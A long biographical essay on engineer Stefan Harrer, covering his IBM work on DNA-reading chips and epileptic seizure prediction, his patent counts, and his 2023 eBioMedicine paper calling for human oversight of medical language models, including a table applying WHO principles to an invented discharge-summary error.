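# Stefan Harrer: from IBM Research to the ethics of medical AI

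## Training and posts, from Munich to Sanofi

Stefan Harrer is a German-born engineer who has spent most of his career applying computing to medicine and biology, first at IBM, then at two Australian research bodies and most recently at the French drug company Sanofi. Readers of AI ethics mostly know him for one article. Harrer (2023), in *Attention is not all you need*, described the dangers of using language models in medicine without human oversight. The article appeared in eBioMedicine in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made such models widely known. It was among the journal's ten most-read pieces that year, according to Creative Destruction Lab's *Stefan Harrer*, a biography on the site of a start-up mentoring programme. The biography calls it a "Lancet article", but eBioMedicine is a separate journal from The Lancet, though it belongs to the same family.

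A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write. Bélisle-Pipon (2024) explains in *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* that the prediction rests on statistical correlations in the training text. A fluent answer can therefore be wrong. Generative AI is the wider class of systems that produce new text, images, sound or code in response to instructions. ChatGPT is a generative AI product built on an LLM.

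Harrer is often described in this literature as an ethicist. The label goes back at least to his employer, Digital Health CRC, which called him a "leading Australian AI ethicist" in *New paper introduces ethics framework for use of generative AI in healthcare*, its press release for the article. The news site Medical Xpress repeated the phrase in *New paper introduces ethics framework for use of generative AI* (2023). Harrer trained as an engineer, and none of his published biographies mentions a degree in ethics or philosophy. He came to ethics through his work at IBM, where he sat on an internal group on neuroethics, the ethics of technologies that read or alter the brain.

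Those biographies are the main source for his career. Employers, conference organisers and universities published them, mostly without a date. They share enough phrasing (he is repeatedly called a "globally recognised scientist" at "the intersection" of AI and health) to suggest that he supplied much of the text. Author lines on papers and a public list of patents provide an independent check on some of the claims. The biographies agree on the main sequence of posts but differ on his degrees, his patents and his title at Sanofi.

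### Education

Harrer grew up near Munich and studied electrical engineering, computer science and technology management at the Technical University of Munich (TU Munich). He did the management training through the Center for Digital Technology and Management (CDTM), a Munich institute that trains selected students alongside their main degree. A CDTM fellowship took him to the University of California, Berkeley, for research in quantum physics and macroeconomics, though none of the biographies explains this unusual combination.

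He then stayed at TU Munich for a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science. While he was working on it, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) awarded him a Karl Chang Innovation Grant, and he spent a year and a half there as a graduate student in a group working on nanofabrication, the making of structures a few billionths of a metre across. His first patent, from his time as a graduate student, is for a device that stamps circuits onto silicon chips, which he has compared to potato printing. These details come from the profile that the Digital Health CRC published when it hired him, which is the fullest account of his early years but gives no dates for his degrees.

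Duke-NUS's *Dr Stefan Harrer*, a later biography on the site of a medical school in Singapore, implies that MIT awarded him at least one degree. It lists his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees as coming from "Technical University of Munich and Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and puts Berkeley next to the CDTM degree in the same way. The other accounts point against this. The Digital Health CRC describes a visiting period at MIT within a Munich doctorate, and Creative Destruction Lab names only TU Munich for the doctorate. The conference organiser Terrapinn, in *Stefan Harrer* (2025), separates "degrees from TU Munich" from "research scholarships" at MIT and Berkeley. The Munich version is much better supported and more specific, since it includes the grant, the group and the length of the stay. The Duke-NUS wording looks like a compression of the same facts.

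### IBM Research, 2008 to 2021

Harrer joined IBM Research in 2008. Streamly's *Stefan Harrer*, a speaker's biography on a video platform, places him from the start at the T.J. Watson Research Center, IBM's main laboratory, north of New York City. The Digital Health CRC's profile lists Albany Nanotech, a chip research site in upstate New York, first. Both accounts could be right if he worked at both sites. In these years he worked on chips that could read DNA.

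In 2011 he moved to Melbourne to help build up IBM's new Australian laboratory. During his time at IBM he was scientific assistant to the head of that laboratory and technical assistant to the vice-president for cognitive computing, as the company then called its AI business. He also joined the neuroethics group, which advised the director of IBM Research. CSIRO, a later employer, lists these advisory posts before the research programme he founded in 2015 but gives no dates for them, so it isn't clear when he first became involved with ethics.

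The 2015 programme, Brain-Inspired Computing, grew into IBM's epilepsy research, which Harrer led across six of the company's laboratories. By the end he was a Senior Technical Staff Member. IBM named him a Master Inventor, an internal honour for prolific patenting, in 2017 and 2020, and elected him to its Academy of Technology in 2018.

### The Digital Health CRC, 2021 to 2023 or 2024

In 2021 Harrer left IBM to become Chief Innovation Officer of the Digital Health Cooperative Research Centre. A Cooperative Research Centre (CRC) is an Australian body that brings together companies, universities and public agencies for applied research. The government partly funds each centre for a fixed term. The Digital Health CRC dates from 2018 (Hospital + Healthcare, *Digital Health CRC appoints Annette Schmiede as Acting CEO*, 2022) and works on the use of data and software in health care.

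The year comes from Streamly. The month is unknown. The centre's own profile has him joining "last month", but the profile carries no date.

His job was to find promising technologies and move them out of the laboratory. His biographies make the centre sound rather like an investment firm. CSIRO calls it a "$200M incubator and fund", and Creative Destruction Lab says it had $200 million "under management". The centre's own press release described it as a funder of digital health research and development. According to CSIRO and Creative Destruction Lab, Harrer was in charge of only the AI part of the portfolio. Duke-NUS adds that he led the vetting of AI and data projects and the strategy for early-stage investment.

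He wrote the eBioMedicine article while in this post, and the article's first page lists the centre as his only affiliation. He was still Chief Innovation Officer on 16 May 2023, when Medical Xpress published the press release.

### CSIRO, to late 2025 or early 2026

He next worked for the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency. CSIRO (2024) describes itself as one of the largest research organisations in the world. Its work includes farming, food, human health and computing.

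No source found gives the month of this move either, but a paper's author list narrows it down. *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design for AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan and carry out several steps, often using other software. Harrer is the fifth of six authors, and the version dated 4 April 2024 places all six at Data61, CSIRO's computing and data arm. The paper first appeared in November 2023, and if that version already listed him with the same affiliation, he had changed jobs by then. It is safe to say only that he arrived between mid-May 2023 and the beginning of April 2024.

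At CSIRO he became Director of AI for Science, and he and colleagues founded a programme to give scientists AI agents as laboratory assistants. Its main product is a platform called Sciansa. A Terrapinn page last updated on 27 November 2025 still listed him in that post, with a talk on Sciansa scheduled for the opening morning of a conference.

### Sanofi

Harrer then moved to Sanofi as a vice-president and global head within research and development. He probably moved between late November 2025 and April 2026, since a copy of his Duke-NUS biography from April already lists him at Sanofi. He may have left CSIRO a little before late November, because conference pages can lag behind a speaker's change of job. No Sanofi announcement confirming the month has surfaced.

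His title is also uncertain. Duke-NUS gives his field as "R&D Data and Computational Sciences", while Creative Destruction Lab gives it as "R&D AI and Data Sciences". Sanofi may have renamed the unit, or one biography may be inexact. The second title is somewhat better supported as the current one, because it was still on Creative Destruction Lab's site in late November 2026, seven months after the copy of the Duke-NUS page was made. Either way, the job concerns data and computation in drug research.

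Harrer's title of "Global Head" does not imply that he runs all of Sanofi's AI, since Matt Truppo has a similar title. Sanofi's *Partner Spotlight* (2026) introduced Truppo in June 2026 as Global Head of Computational & AI Strategy for research and development. Sanofi also has a Chief Digital Officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, who reports directly to the chief executive, Belén Garijo. It is not public how Harrer and Truppo divide their responsibilities or whether one reports to the other.

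The management above him changed within months of his arrival. On 22 June 2026 Sanofi (2026) announced that Houman Ashrafian, its head of research and development, was leaving and that Paulo Fontoura would succeed him on 1 September. Fontoura is a neurologist who came from Xaira Therapeutics, a company built around generative AI for drug discovery, so the change does not look like a retreat from Harrer's field. In July Garijo also reduced the executive committee. *Sanofi fait évoluer son Comité exécutif pour préparer son prochain chapitre stratégique* (MyPharma Editions, 2026) lists eight members, all executive vice-presidents, a rank above Harrer's, so his absence from the list is not evidence that he left.

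Harrer probably stayed at Sanofi after Fontoura took over. Creative Destruction Lab still listed Sanofi as his employer almost three months later, and nothing suggests he left. This evidence is thin, because the page may not have been edited since the spring.

### Side roles and honours

Since 2018 Harrer has been an adjunct professor at the University of Technology Sydney, where he advises the engineering and IT faculty on making its courses useful to employers. Duke-NUS and Creative Destruction Lab both describe him as a scientific adviser at Harvard Medical School, but neither names a department or project. He mentors start-ups at Creative Destruction Lab's Melbourne and Paris sites. In 2023 he was a member of the Coalition for Health AI, an American group that draws up guidance on the use of AI in medicine.

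His biographies also list a seat on a Harvard Business Review advisory council, senior membership of the engineers' association IEEE, membership of the New York Academy of Sciences, and former membership of the Forbes Technology Council. The last two charge members fees, so belonging to them is a weaker sign of scientific standing than it might sound. IBM's honours are better evidence of how his peers there rated him as an inventor.

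### Counting the patents

Nearly every biography of Harrer leads with his number of patents, but the number varies. When he arrived in 2021, the Digital Health CRC counted 61 issued and more than 50 pending. CSIRO and Terrapinn gave 74 granted patents, but after he joined Sanofi, Duke-NUS gave 72 and Creative Destruction Lab gave 73. A total of granted patents should not normally fall, so at least some of these figures are careless.

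Patent Leaderboard, a website that tallies American patents by inventor, lists 61 on its page *Stefan Harrer*. The 2021 profile gives the same number, but this is a coincidence, because six of the 61 date from 2022 or later, which leaves at most 55 by the end of 2021. The website is also not very reliable. Its page for 2018 places him in "Melbourne, NY", and the site credits him with a patent for a sorting device owned by the Beumer Group, a German maker of conveyor systems, and with one owned by the telecoms company Alcatel. The Beumer patent has no co-inventors and looks nothing like his other work, and both may well be by other men called Stefan Harrer.

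Without those two, 59 American patents remain. Duke-NUS and Creative Destruction Lab both count "US and international" patents together, and companies often patent one invention in several countries, so a total in the low seventies is plausible. The evidence best fits a count of roughly 60 American patents and somewhat over 70 in total.

IBM owns 55 of the 61 patents listed on the website, and Harrer is one of several inventors on nearly all of the recent ones. Creative Destruction Lab's description of him as "inventor on 73 patents" is therefore more accurate than CSIRO's statement that he "holds" 74. Of the 25 most recent, at least nine have titles about non-medical subjects such as media streaming, essay marking, technical support and heat maps for video games. The rest include patents on tiny pores for reading DNA and on software for recognising and predicting epileptic seizures, the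 two lines of work that made his name at IBM.

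## Research at IBM on DNA chips and epilepsy

### The DNA Transistor

Harrer's patents on DNA-reading pores came out of the DNA Transistor, a joint project of IBM and 454, the DNA-sequencing business of the Swiss drug company Roche. Most sequencing machines of the time copied a piece of DNA many times and used a camera to follow chemical reactions on the copies. IBM and Roche wanted a chip that could read a single molecule electrically.

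The chip has a thin membrane between two chambers of salt water, with a hole in it a few billionths of a metre wide. DNA carries a negative charge, so a voltage across the membrane pulls a strand through the hole towards the positive side. DNA's four chemical letters have to go through in single file, and they differ slightly in shape and electrical properties, so a sensor at the hole could in principle identify them one after another. But a free strand moves too fast for the electronics to tell one letter from the next. IBM's design therefore lined the hole with alternating layers of metal and insulator. Voltages on the metal layers hold the charged strand in place, and switching them lets it move forward one small step at a time. The device is called a DNA transistor because a transistor also uses a voltage to control the movement of charge.

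Harrer worked on the project as a surface chemist and obtained close to 20 patents from it, according to the Digital Health CRC. Surface chemistry matters in this kind of device because the DNA strand stays close to the wall of the hole and can stick to it. The centre's profile gives no details of his experiments.

### From a brain-like chip to epilepsy

Brain-Inspired Computing, the programme Harrer founded in Melbourne in 2015, used IBM's TrueNorth, a chip the size of a postage stamp with circuits that imitate nerve cells. TrueNorth runs neural networks, which are programs containing many numbers that are adjusted during training until the program sorts examples correctly. The chip needs less than 0.07 watts of power.

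The Melbourne group tried the chip on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp or, in some patients, inside the skull. In an early experiment reported by R&D World, volunteers clenched their left and right hands, and a network designed for the chip classified the recordings with at most 76% accuracy. Harrer told *Wired* that the group wanted to put the chip in a wearable device that would work with a brain implant and monitor the wearer around the clock.

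Epilepsy suited this plan because about a third of patients don't improve with drugs or other treatment. Harrer argued in IEEE Spectrum's *A wearable chip to predict seizures* that a warning might be the only thing that gave them some control over the disease. But predicting a seizure before it begins is much harder than detecting one that is under way or already recorded. Mark Cook, a neurologist at the University of Melbourne who worked with Harrer's group, told IEEE EMBS, a society for biomedical engineers, that a few seconds' notice is more like detection. He also thought a warning that covered the next 48 hours would not be very useful.

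### How a recording becomes a warning

*Epileptic Seizure Prediction Using Big Data and Deep Learning* (Kiral-Kornek, Roy and colleagues, 2018) used recordings of ten patients from an earlier trial, which Cook's team had run and published in 2013. In that trial, surgeons implanted 16 electrodes inside each patient's skull, and a handheld device alerted patients when a seizure was likely. The recordings of the ten patients cover more than 16 years in total and include 2,817 seizures.

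Experts had marked every seizure in the recordings. The researchers turned each segment of the signal into a spectrogram, which shows how strong the slow and fast brain waves are from moment to moment. They added the hour of the day, because many patients tend to have seizures at particular times. They labeled segments from the 15 minutes before a seizure "pre-seizure" and all other segments outside seizures "normal". They trained the network on equal numbers of both, because otherwise it could have scored well by classifying nearly every segment as "normal".

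The team trained the network on the first two months of a patient's data. The network then classified the next month's segments, and the team retrained it every month, leaving out the oldest data because brain signals drift over time. The last stage worked like a leaky bucket. Each pre-seizure result added some water, the water drained away with time, and the alarm went on only when the bucket was full. Patients could choose a smaller bucket to reduce the risk of missing a seizure, or a larger one to get fewer false alarms.

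The researchers used only old recordings, so no patient received a warning from the network. They replayed the recordings in time order so that the network never trained on data from the future.

### Measuring the warnings

Sensitivity is the share of seizures that the system warns of, and time in warning is the share of all time that the warning light is on. Neither measure is very useful without the other. Suppose a patient has 20 seizures in 100 days. A light that is always on catches all 20, but the patient learns nothing from it. A light that is on for only five days is much less of a nuisance, but if it catches one seizure it has done no better than chance, since a light that came on at random for five days would also catch about one. A light that is on for 27 days and catches 14 seizures has a sensitivity of 70%, while a random light would catch 27% of them, or about five. Researchers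 call the difference, here 43 percentage points, the improvement over chance.

The IBM system performed close to this last case. Kiral-Kornek and colleagues reported an average sensitivity of 68.6%, with the warning light on 26.9% of the time, and an improvement over chance of 42.3 percentage points. The system beat chance for all ten patients, but a typical patient would still have spent about six and a half hours a day with the light on.

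The results varied a lot between patients. For one patient with 368 seizures, the system caught 71%, which was above average, but the light was on for more than half the time and the improvement was only 18 points. Another patient had just 12 seizures in the trial, so the first network had four to train on, and the system caught fewer than half. For eight of the ten patients, the typical gap between alarm and seizure was under an hour, though some alarms lasted about six hours. Changing the settings for one patient raised sensitivity from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the time the light was on from 43% to 55%.

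I would not make much of the comparison with older methods.

The network beat the algorithm from Cook's original trial for six of the ten patients, in one case raising the improvement over chance from 6 points to about 40. But for the patient with 12 seizures, the old algorithm scored 97 points and the network 40. The two teams tested on different stretches of data, Cook's on 16% of the recordings and IBM's on 89%. The longer test is a more convincing advance than the higher scores. For one patient, a forecast based only on the time of day, from earlier work by Philippa Karoly, did better than the network (30 points against 24), though it was also tested on a different stretch of data.

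The TrueNorth chip was used only at the end, on one patient's recordings. The improvement over chance fell from 50 points on a large computer to 41 on the chip, which works with less precise numbers. The chip used less than 0.04 watts, about as much as a hearing aid.

IEEE Spectrum described Harrer as the leader of the project. He was first author of an earlier conference abstract on the system, *A mobile and tunable seizure prediction system using deep-learning* (Harrer, Kiral-Kornek and colleagues, 2017). He is last author of the 2018 article and, according to its statement of contributions, helped prepare the data, design the study, analyse the results and write the text. Isabell Kiral-Kornek, Subhrajit Roy, Benjamin Mashford, Thomas Carroll and Daniel Payne built the networks, and Mashford programmed the chip. From the university, Cook contributed the trial and his clinical knowledge,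 and Dean Freestone and the biomedical engineer David Grayden helped design the study.

### Reading scalp recordings faster

The group's next large study was about detecting seizures in scalp EEG recordings. Neurologists still read these recordings by eye, and may have to go through 24 hours of signal to find a few minutes of seizure. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence systems for assisting neurologists* (Roy, Kiral and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-month contest inside IBM to shorten the search. In total, 87 people in 25 teams worked with recordings of 365 patients from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia. Five teams finished with valid entries.

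The researchers took 75% sensitivity as the level of a human reader. At that level, the best entry cut a day's recording 142-fold to about ten minutes, of which three were real seizure and seven were false alarms. At sensitivities above 90%, the reduction was 22- to 28-fold, which leaves up to about an hour to read.

The ten-minute figure looks optimistic. It allows about seven minutes for the best entry's 427 false alarms a day, or one second of recording for each. A neurologist would surely want to see more of the signal than that. At ten seconds for each false alarm, the neurologist would read about 74 minutes of signal, a reduction of roughly 20 times, which is still useful. Roy and colleagues acknowledged that they did not measure how much time neurologists would save.

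Hundreds of false alarms a day also make the software unsuitable for live alerts, since human readers raise only about one a day. The paper therefore proposed using it as a filter that picks out suspicious stretches for a neurologist, who decides which are seizures. It argued that only this combination makes the work more efficient, and that AI assists the expert without replacing them. Harrer made a similar argument about language models two years later.

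Better records would help drug trials as well as individual patients. Seizure diaries kept by hand are only about 50% accurate, partly because a seizure can leave patients unable to notice or remember it. Epilepsy drug trials that rely on these diaries therefore measure their main result poorly. Harrer had reviewed the wider subject in 2019 in *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design*, written with Pratik Shah, Bhavna Antony and Jianying Hu. Roy and colleagues cite the review in support of continuous monitoring with AI, which lets doctors see how a patient responds to treatment and can make trials more efficient.

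Harrer and Gustavo Stolovitzky, of IBM's laboratory in New York State, shared final responsibility for the 2021 article. Harrer helped design the contest and its platform, prepare the data and evaluate the entries. The contestants wrote the detection software, and Joseph Picone and Iyad Obeid of Temple University collected the recordings.

### Wristbands and the "world-first"

In its account of the epilepsy programme, CSIRO's biography credits Harrer with attracting more than $20 million and building, "in a world-first", AI that predicts seizures using a wearable. It names Boston Children's Hospital among the partners. The published studies do not support the claim about seizure prediction.

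*Deep learning from wristband sensor data* (Meisel, El Atrache and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of seizure prediction at Boston Children's Hospital. Fifty patients wore a band on the wrist or ankle that recorded movement, skin conductance, temperature and blood pulse. The researchers trained a network to tell the hour before a seizure from normal periods, and it beat chance in 30 of the 50 patients. In a stricter test, with training only on earlier data, it beat chance in 9 of 21. They did not calculate false alarm rates or warning times, so this was an early test of feasibility. All six authors were from the hospital, one of them also from a clinic in Dresden. None was from IBM, and Harrer was not among them. The hospital's *Predicting pediatric seizures with a wristband* likewise credits the "first human feasibility study" of the idea to its neurologist Tobias Loddenkemper and his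 colleagues.

Harrer's own wristband papers with the hospital are about detection. *Seizure detection using wearable sensors and machine learning* (Tang, El Atrache et al., 2021) covers 94 patients and 548 seizures. Its best general model scored 0.752 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model for generalised tonic-clonic seizures, the convulsions that most people associate with epilepsy, scored 0.976. Harrer was one of four authors who contributed equally, with Jianbin Tang of IBM and Rima El Atrache and Loddenkemper of the hospital.

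He also co-authored the larger follow-up by Yu, El Atrache and colleagues (2023), *Artificial intelligence‐enhanced epileptic seizure detection by wearables*. With data from 166 patients and 900 seizures, Yu and colleagues reached 83.9% sensitivity, but more than a third of the seizure-free segments set off a false alarm.

| Study | Where the sensors were | Task | Patients | Harrer an author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
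| Kiral-Kornek and colleagues | Inside the skull | Prediction | 10 | Yes |
| Meisel and colleagues | Wrist or ankle | Prediction | 50 | No |
| Roy and colleagues | Scalp | Detection | 365 | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | Wrist or ankle | Detection | 94 | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Wrist or ankle | Detection | 166 | Yes |

The biography probably conflates several projects. The 2018 system predicted seizures using a chip small enough to wear, but its signal came from surgically implanted electrodes. Harrer was more careful at the time, speaking in the University of Melbourne's *Personalised epilepsy seizure prediction a possibility with AI* of the potential to create a wearable warning system. IBM may have had unpublished wristband results, and Christian Meisel, who led the 2019 study, later co-wrote the detection paper with Harrer. Without such results, the biography's claim is wrong as worded.

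### Where the devices stand

Other groups have since tested wearable seizure forecasting outside the hospital. *Forecasting Seizure Likelihood With Wearable Technology*, from July 2021, used smartwatch data on heart rate, sleep and step counts from 11 people followed over an average of more than 14 months. Later that year, *Ambulatory seizure forecasting with a wrist-worn device*, by Nasseri, Pal Attia and colleagues, reported on forecasts in daily life. Freestone and Ewan Nurse, who co-wrote it with them, had worked with Harrer on the 2018 study.

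Seizure detection is still much closer to everyday use than forecasting. According to the review *Ambulatory seizure detection*, several medically certified wrist and arm devices reliably detect generalised tonic-clonic seizures, but such seizures make up less than 15% of those in people with uncontrolled epilepsy. The review found no evidence that the devices reduce the risk of sudden death. In April 2026 *From prehospital care to the emergency department* found that the clinical use of AI on EEG had mostly focused on helping doctors detect and diagnose seizures, and that forecasting lagged behind. According to *The research progress of wearable digital health technologies in epilepsy management*, from March 2026, systems that would detect or predict a seizure and trigger treatment were still in development.

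The approach of the 2021 contest has held up better than the wearable predictor. The May 2026 review *Rewiring the brain* rated AI-assisted EEG reading as the strongest candidate for early clinical use under a doctor's supervision. Its best example is SCORE-AI, a network trained on 30,493 routine recordings. In one test across several hospitals, SCORE-AI correctly cleared 90% of cases without the condition (its specificity), compared with 73.3% for the consensus of three experts. The experts had higher sensitivity, at 93.3% compared with 86.7% for SCORE-AI.

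### AI as a second reader of mammograms

IBM's seizure contest borrowed its format from DREAM, a series of open biomedical competitions in which contestants submit software but cannot download the patients' data. Harrer took part in the DREAM contest on breast screening, which ran in 2016 and 2017. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) reported the results in JAMA Network Open. Harrer is 34th of more than 70 authors, and the author list is the only evidence of his involvement. Stolovitzky was among the senior authors.

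The contest attracted 126 teams. The organisers tested the software on mammograms from an American health provider and Sweden's national screening programme, using over 310,000 examinations, including those for training. To make the comparison fair, they set each program to catch the same share of cancers as the radiologists, 85.9% in the American data. The best single program cleared 66.3% of the women without cancer, a combination of the eight best cleared 76.1%, and radiologists cleared 90.5%. When the organisers combined the programs' scores with the radiologist's decision, the figure rose to 92%.

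That is a small gain, but so many women are screened that Schaffter and colleagues estimated it could spare more than half a million American women a year from unnecessary follow-up tests. The benefit depended on how many radiologists read each mammogram. In Sweden, where two radiologists read every mammogram, adding the software to their joint decision did not help (specificity was 98.1% with it and 98.5% without). The researchers thought this was partly because they had trained the combination on the decisions of single radiologists.

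The combination was also only a formula. No radiologist saw the software's score before making a decision, so the study did not show whether doctors would correct the software's mistakes or start to follow them.

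## The Digital Health CRC and the case for supervised medical language models

When Harrer joined the Digital Health CRC in 2021, he went from building medical software to helping decide which software other people should build. The federal government had contributed $55 million to the $200 million centre, according to *$200 million Digital Health CRC launched* (2021), an announcement by South Australia's Department for Trade and Investment. Members of a CRC normally contribute the rest, partly as staff time and equipment, so the "$200M" in Harrer's biographies was probably never cash that anyone could invest freely.

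### What the centre funded

Digital Health CRC signed 13 joint projects in the year to June 2023, according to its *Annual Report FY2022/23* (2023). Hospital + Healthcare's *Digital health project hopes to improve hospital decision-making* (2021) describes an earlier three-year, $1.5 million collaboration on clinical decision support, software that advises doctors while they work. The partners were New South Wales health agencies, two universities and the software company Alcidion. The centre also lists internships on generative AI and on using AI for clinical coding, which turns a patient's notes into standard codes.

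Harrer's own influence on particular projects is hard to document. The clearest link is to a platform that would use AI on cancer patients' records, which hospitals keep in separate systems and are reluctant to share. Speaking for the centre in Hospital + Healthcare's *AI-backed platform to use cancer patient data*, he said that bringing the partners together could change how health data is stored and shared. The article shows that he publicly backed the project, but not that he chose or designed it.

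The portfolio Harrer is said to have run included two other AI projects. The health technology news site Pulse+IT reported in June 2022 on the launch of an AI platform to support genetic counselling. It also reported that the centre had cancelled a project on AI and middle-ear infections after approving and fully funding it. Harrer's part in either decision is unclear. In March 2022 the centre had lost its third chief executive in four years, and Annette Schmiede took over.

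Harrer's job included some salesmanship. In July 2023 he gave a talk in Sydney for investors and company founders, *Australia's Value Proposition for Foreign Direct Investment in Digital Health*, using some material from the government's trade commission. One slide, credited to his 2021 Forbes article "Commercialising Digital Health", shows a "digital health value chain" in which data moves from a patient's device through cloud storage and AI analysis to doctors and insurers. The requirements listed on the slide include explainability, transparency, fairness, purpose and accountability, so he had drawn up ethical criteria for medical AI for a business audience well before ChatGPT.

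### From neuroethics to ChatGPT

Harrer's interest in ethics predates the Forbes article. Duke-NUS credits him with contributing to IBM's strategy on AI ethics, and he sat on the company's neuroethics group, though his biographies don't include the group's recommendations. When he joined the Digital Health CRC, he said the essential principles for putting AI into real use were "transparency, explainability, accountability, privacy and robustness". Four of those five became headings in the 2023 paper. The other headings, on fairness and on values and purpose, overlap with the Forbes diagram.

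He already held the paper's main position too. In a 2021 interview with McClure, *AI is a fundamental shift, not a passing fad*, he said that AI and a human decision-maker together often do better than either alone. The interview is promotional, since the centre paid for it as part of an awards sponsorship, but the view fits the seizure and mammography studies he had worked on. Medtech Insight's *QUOTED. Stefan Harrer* reported his comment on a COVID-19 panel that digital tools should support the contact between carer and patient, not replace it.

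In the same interview McClure reported Harrer's hopes for software that reads medical records and picks out the relevant passages for a doctor. Such software can miss a passage or pick the wrong one, but whatever it shows the doctor comes from the record. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, writes new sentences, and some of them may have no basis in any record. That difference is a good reason for someone enthusiastic about language software in 2021 to be alarmed by it in 2023. "LLMs used to be boring and safe," Harrer said in the press release from Digital Health CRC. "They have become exciting and dangerous."

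Harrer wrote the paper quickly. It cites a news story from 7 February 2023 and treats GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, as still to come.

Harrer's experience at IBM gave him another motive. He writes that he more than once had "a front row seat" when promising medical AI fell into a "rejection spiral" because its makers had not developed it with the doctors and patients meant to use it. He warns that trust is easy to lose and very hard to win back. He names no product, so readers cannot tell whether he means the epilepsy work or something else at IBM, or check his explanation of why it failed.

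The paper also declares as an interest that Harrer is an inventor on a granted American patent, "Cognitive Natural Language Generation with Style Model". IBM owns nearly all his patents and probably this one, so he may have had little money at stake. The patent suggests that he worked on text-generating software before he criticised it.

### Three limits of language models

The title *Attention is not all you need* reverses that of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. "Attention" is the step in which the network calculates which other words in a text matter most for the one it is processing.

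Harrer begins with how ChatGPT was trained. It first learned to predict words from internet text. People then ranked its answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to steer it towards the kind they preferred. In Harrer's view, models trained this way are "stochastic parrots", a term from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues for programs that string together likely words without understanding them. He derives three limits from this lack of understanding.

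The first comes from the training text, which mixes facts with errors, prejudice and harmful material. A model can reproduce any of it. Galactica, a chatbot that Meta built for science, wrote a detailed account of the health benefits of eating crushed glass. Common sense would protect most readers from following it, but Harrer points out that in June 2020 America's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had to warn the public not to drink bleach against COVID-19. He also worried that false AI-written text could enter public sources of knowledge and then become training data for the next models, a feedback loop he described in The Medical Republic's *Ethical traps ahead for AI in health*.

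A model also cannot determine whether its answer is true, so it cannot flag a false one. Harrer quotes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which distinguishes the liar, who knows the truth and works against it, from the bullshitter, who pays no attention to it. Like the bullshitter, a model can sound confident whether or not its answer is accurate.

The third limit is that a model can answer the same question differently each time, because its output is partly random. One correct answer therefore does not guarantee another, and a hospital cannot rely on testing a system once. This is the least serious of the limits because developers can remove most of the randomness, although the model may then give the same wrong answer every time.

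Harrer concludes that people have to supervise both a model's inputs and its outputs. A model will answer a badly framed question as fluently as a good one, so someone has to check that the question made sense and compare the answer with what they know about the world. His example in The Medical Republic is a doctor who asks an AI system to read a patient's documents and write a report. The system cannot detect its own omissions, so an expert has to vet every report closely.

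This conclusion requires only that LLMs sometimes make serious mistakes without flagging them. A reader who thinks LLMs understand language in some sense could still accept the conclusion.

The time that checking takes is a bigger difficulty. The main practical benefit Harrer hopes for is saving time, and he cites estimates that paperwork takes up between a quarter and half of a doctor's working day and a fifth of a nurse's. But a doctor can't find an omission in a draft without going back to the records, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Harrer warns that employers tend to underestimate the work of clinicians who review training data, but he doesn't estimate how much time would still be saved if doctors checked every answer.

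### Against bans and against scaling

By early 2023 some schools, journals and conferences had banned ChatGPT. Harrer calls this an understandable first reaction but says that a ban "cannot and should not be a solution". He doesn't argue the point at length, but his reason seems to be that a ban would give up benefits such as drafting reports and insurance letters, putting medical jargon into plain words, writing practice questions for students and matching patients to clinical trials. He would rather educate users, agree on codes of conduct and let the courts clarify who is responsible for what. He doesn't discuss a temporary ban on unapproved chatbots in hospitals, although his demand for regulatory approval would have much the same effect.

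He is much firmer about scaling, the strategy of improving models with more training data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). He argues that because the limits are "systemic", larger models of the same design will amplify the problems. This part of the case does depend on his claim about understanding. Scaling is futile if errors come from a lack of comprehension that no amount of data can supply, but more data and better training could reduce errors that come from gaps in what the model has learned. Harrer assumes the first explanation and offers no test to distinguish it from the second.

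He proposes two technical alternatives. The first is to give AI systems "models of the world", internal representations of how things work that would let them plan and reason. His example is CICERO, a Meta program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy by combining a language model with planning. The second is to train smaller models on carefully chosen medical data. Developers can't simply collect health records from the internet, so they will have to manage with less data anyway. Smaller models also use less energy, and hospitals could afford to help build them, which would bring in people outside the big technology companies.

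Harrer is wrong to include Med-PaLM, Google's medical chatbot, among his examples of smaller alternatives to ever larger models. Google made it by adapting a general model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. Med-PaLM is better evidence for careful medical tuning than for small size, and Harrer notes that its answers were still more likely to cause harm than those of human experts.

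### The framework, applied to a discharge summary

The paper centres on a two-page table. In it, Harrer lists risks specific to LLMs under each of the six broad principles for AI in health that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2021.

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a family doctor what happened to a patient in hospital. A 72-year-old woman is admitted while taking a blood thinner. She bleeds on the second day, and her doctors stop the drug until a check-up two weeks later. The tool reads her notes but copies the drug list from the admission form and writes that she should keep taking the blood thinner. The example is invented, but the risks in the middle column come from Harrer.

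| WHO principle | Risk in Harrer's table | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Human autonomy | Nobody checks the output, or developers use patient data without consent | The letter goes out unread, and the woman never learns that software wrote it |
| Well-being and safety | False content harms a patient | She takes the drug and bleeds again |
| Transparency and explainability | Nobody explains the tool's limits or labels its text | The family doctor assumes a colleague wrote the drug list |
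| Responsibility and accountability | No one answers for a bad outcome | Hospital and supplier blame each other |
| Inclusiveness and equity | Developers choose training data because it is easy to get | The tool learned from one city hospital and does worse on notes from rural clinics |
| Responsiveness and sustainability | Nobody audits the tool once it is in use | A software update makes drug errors more common, and no one notices |

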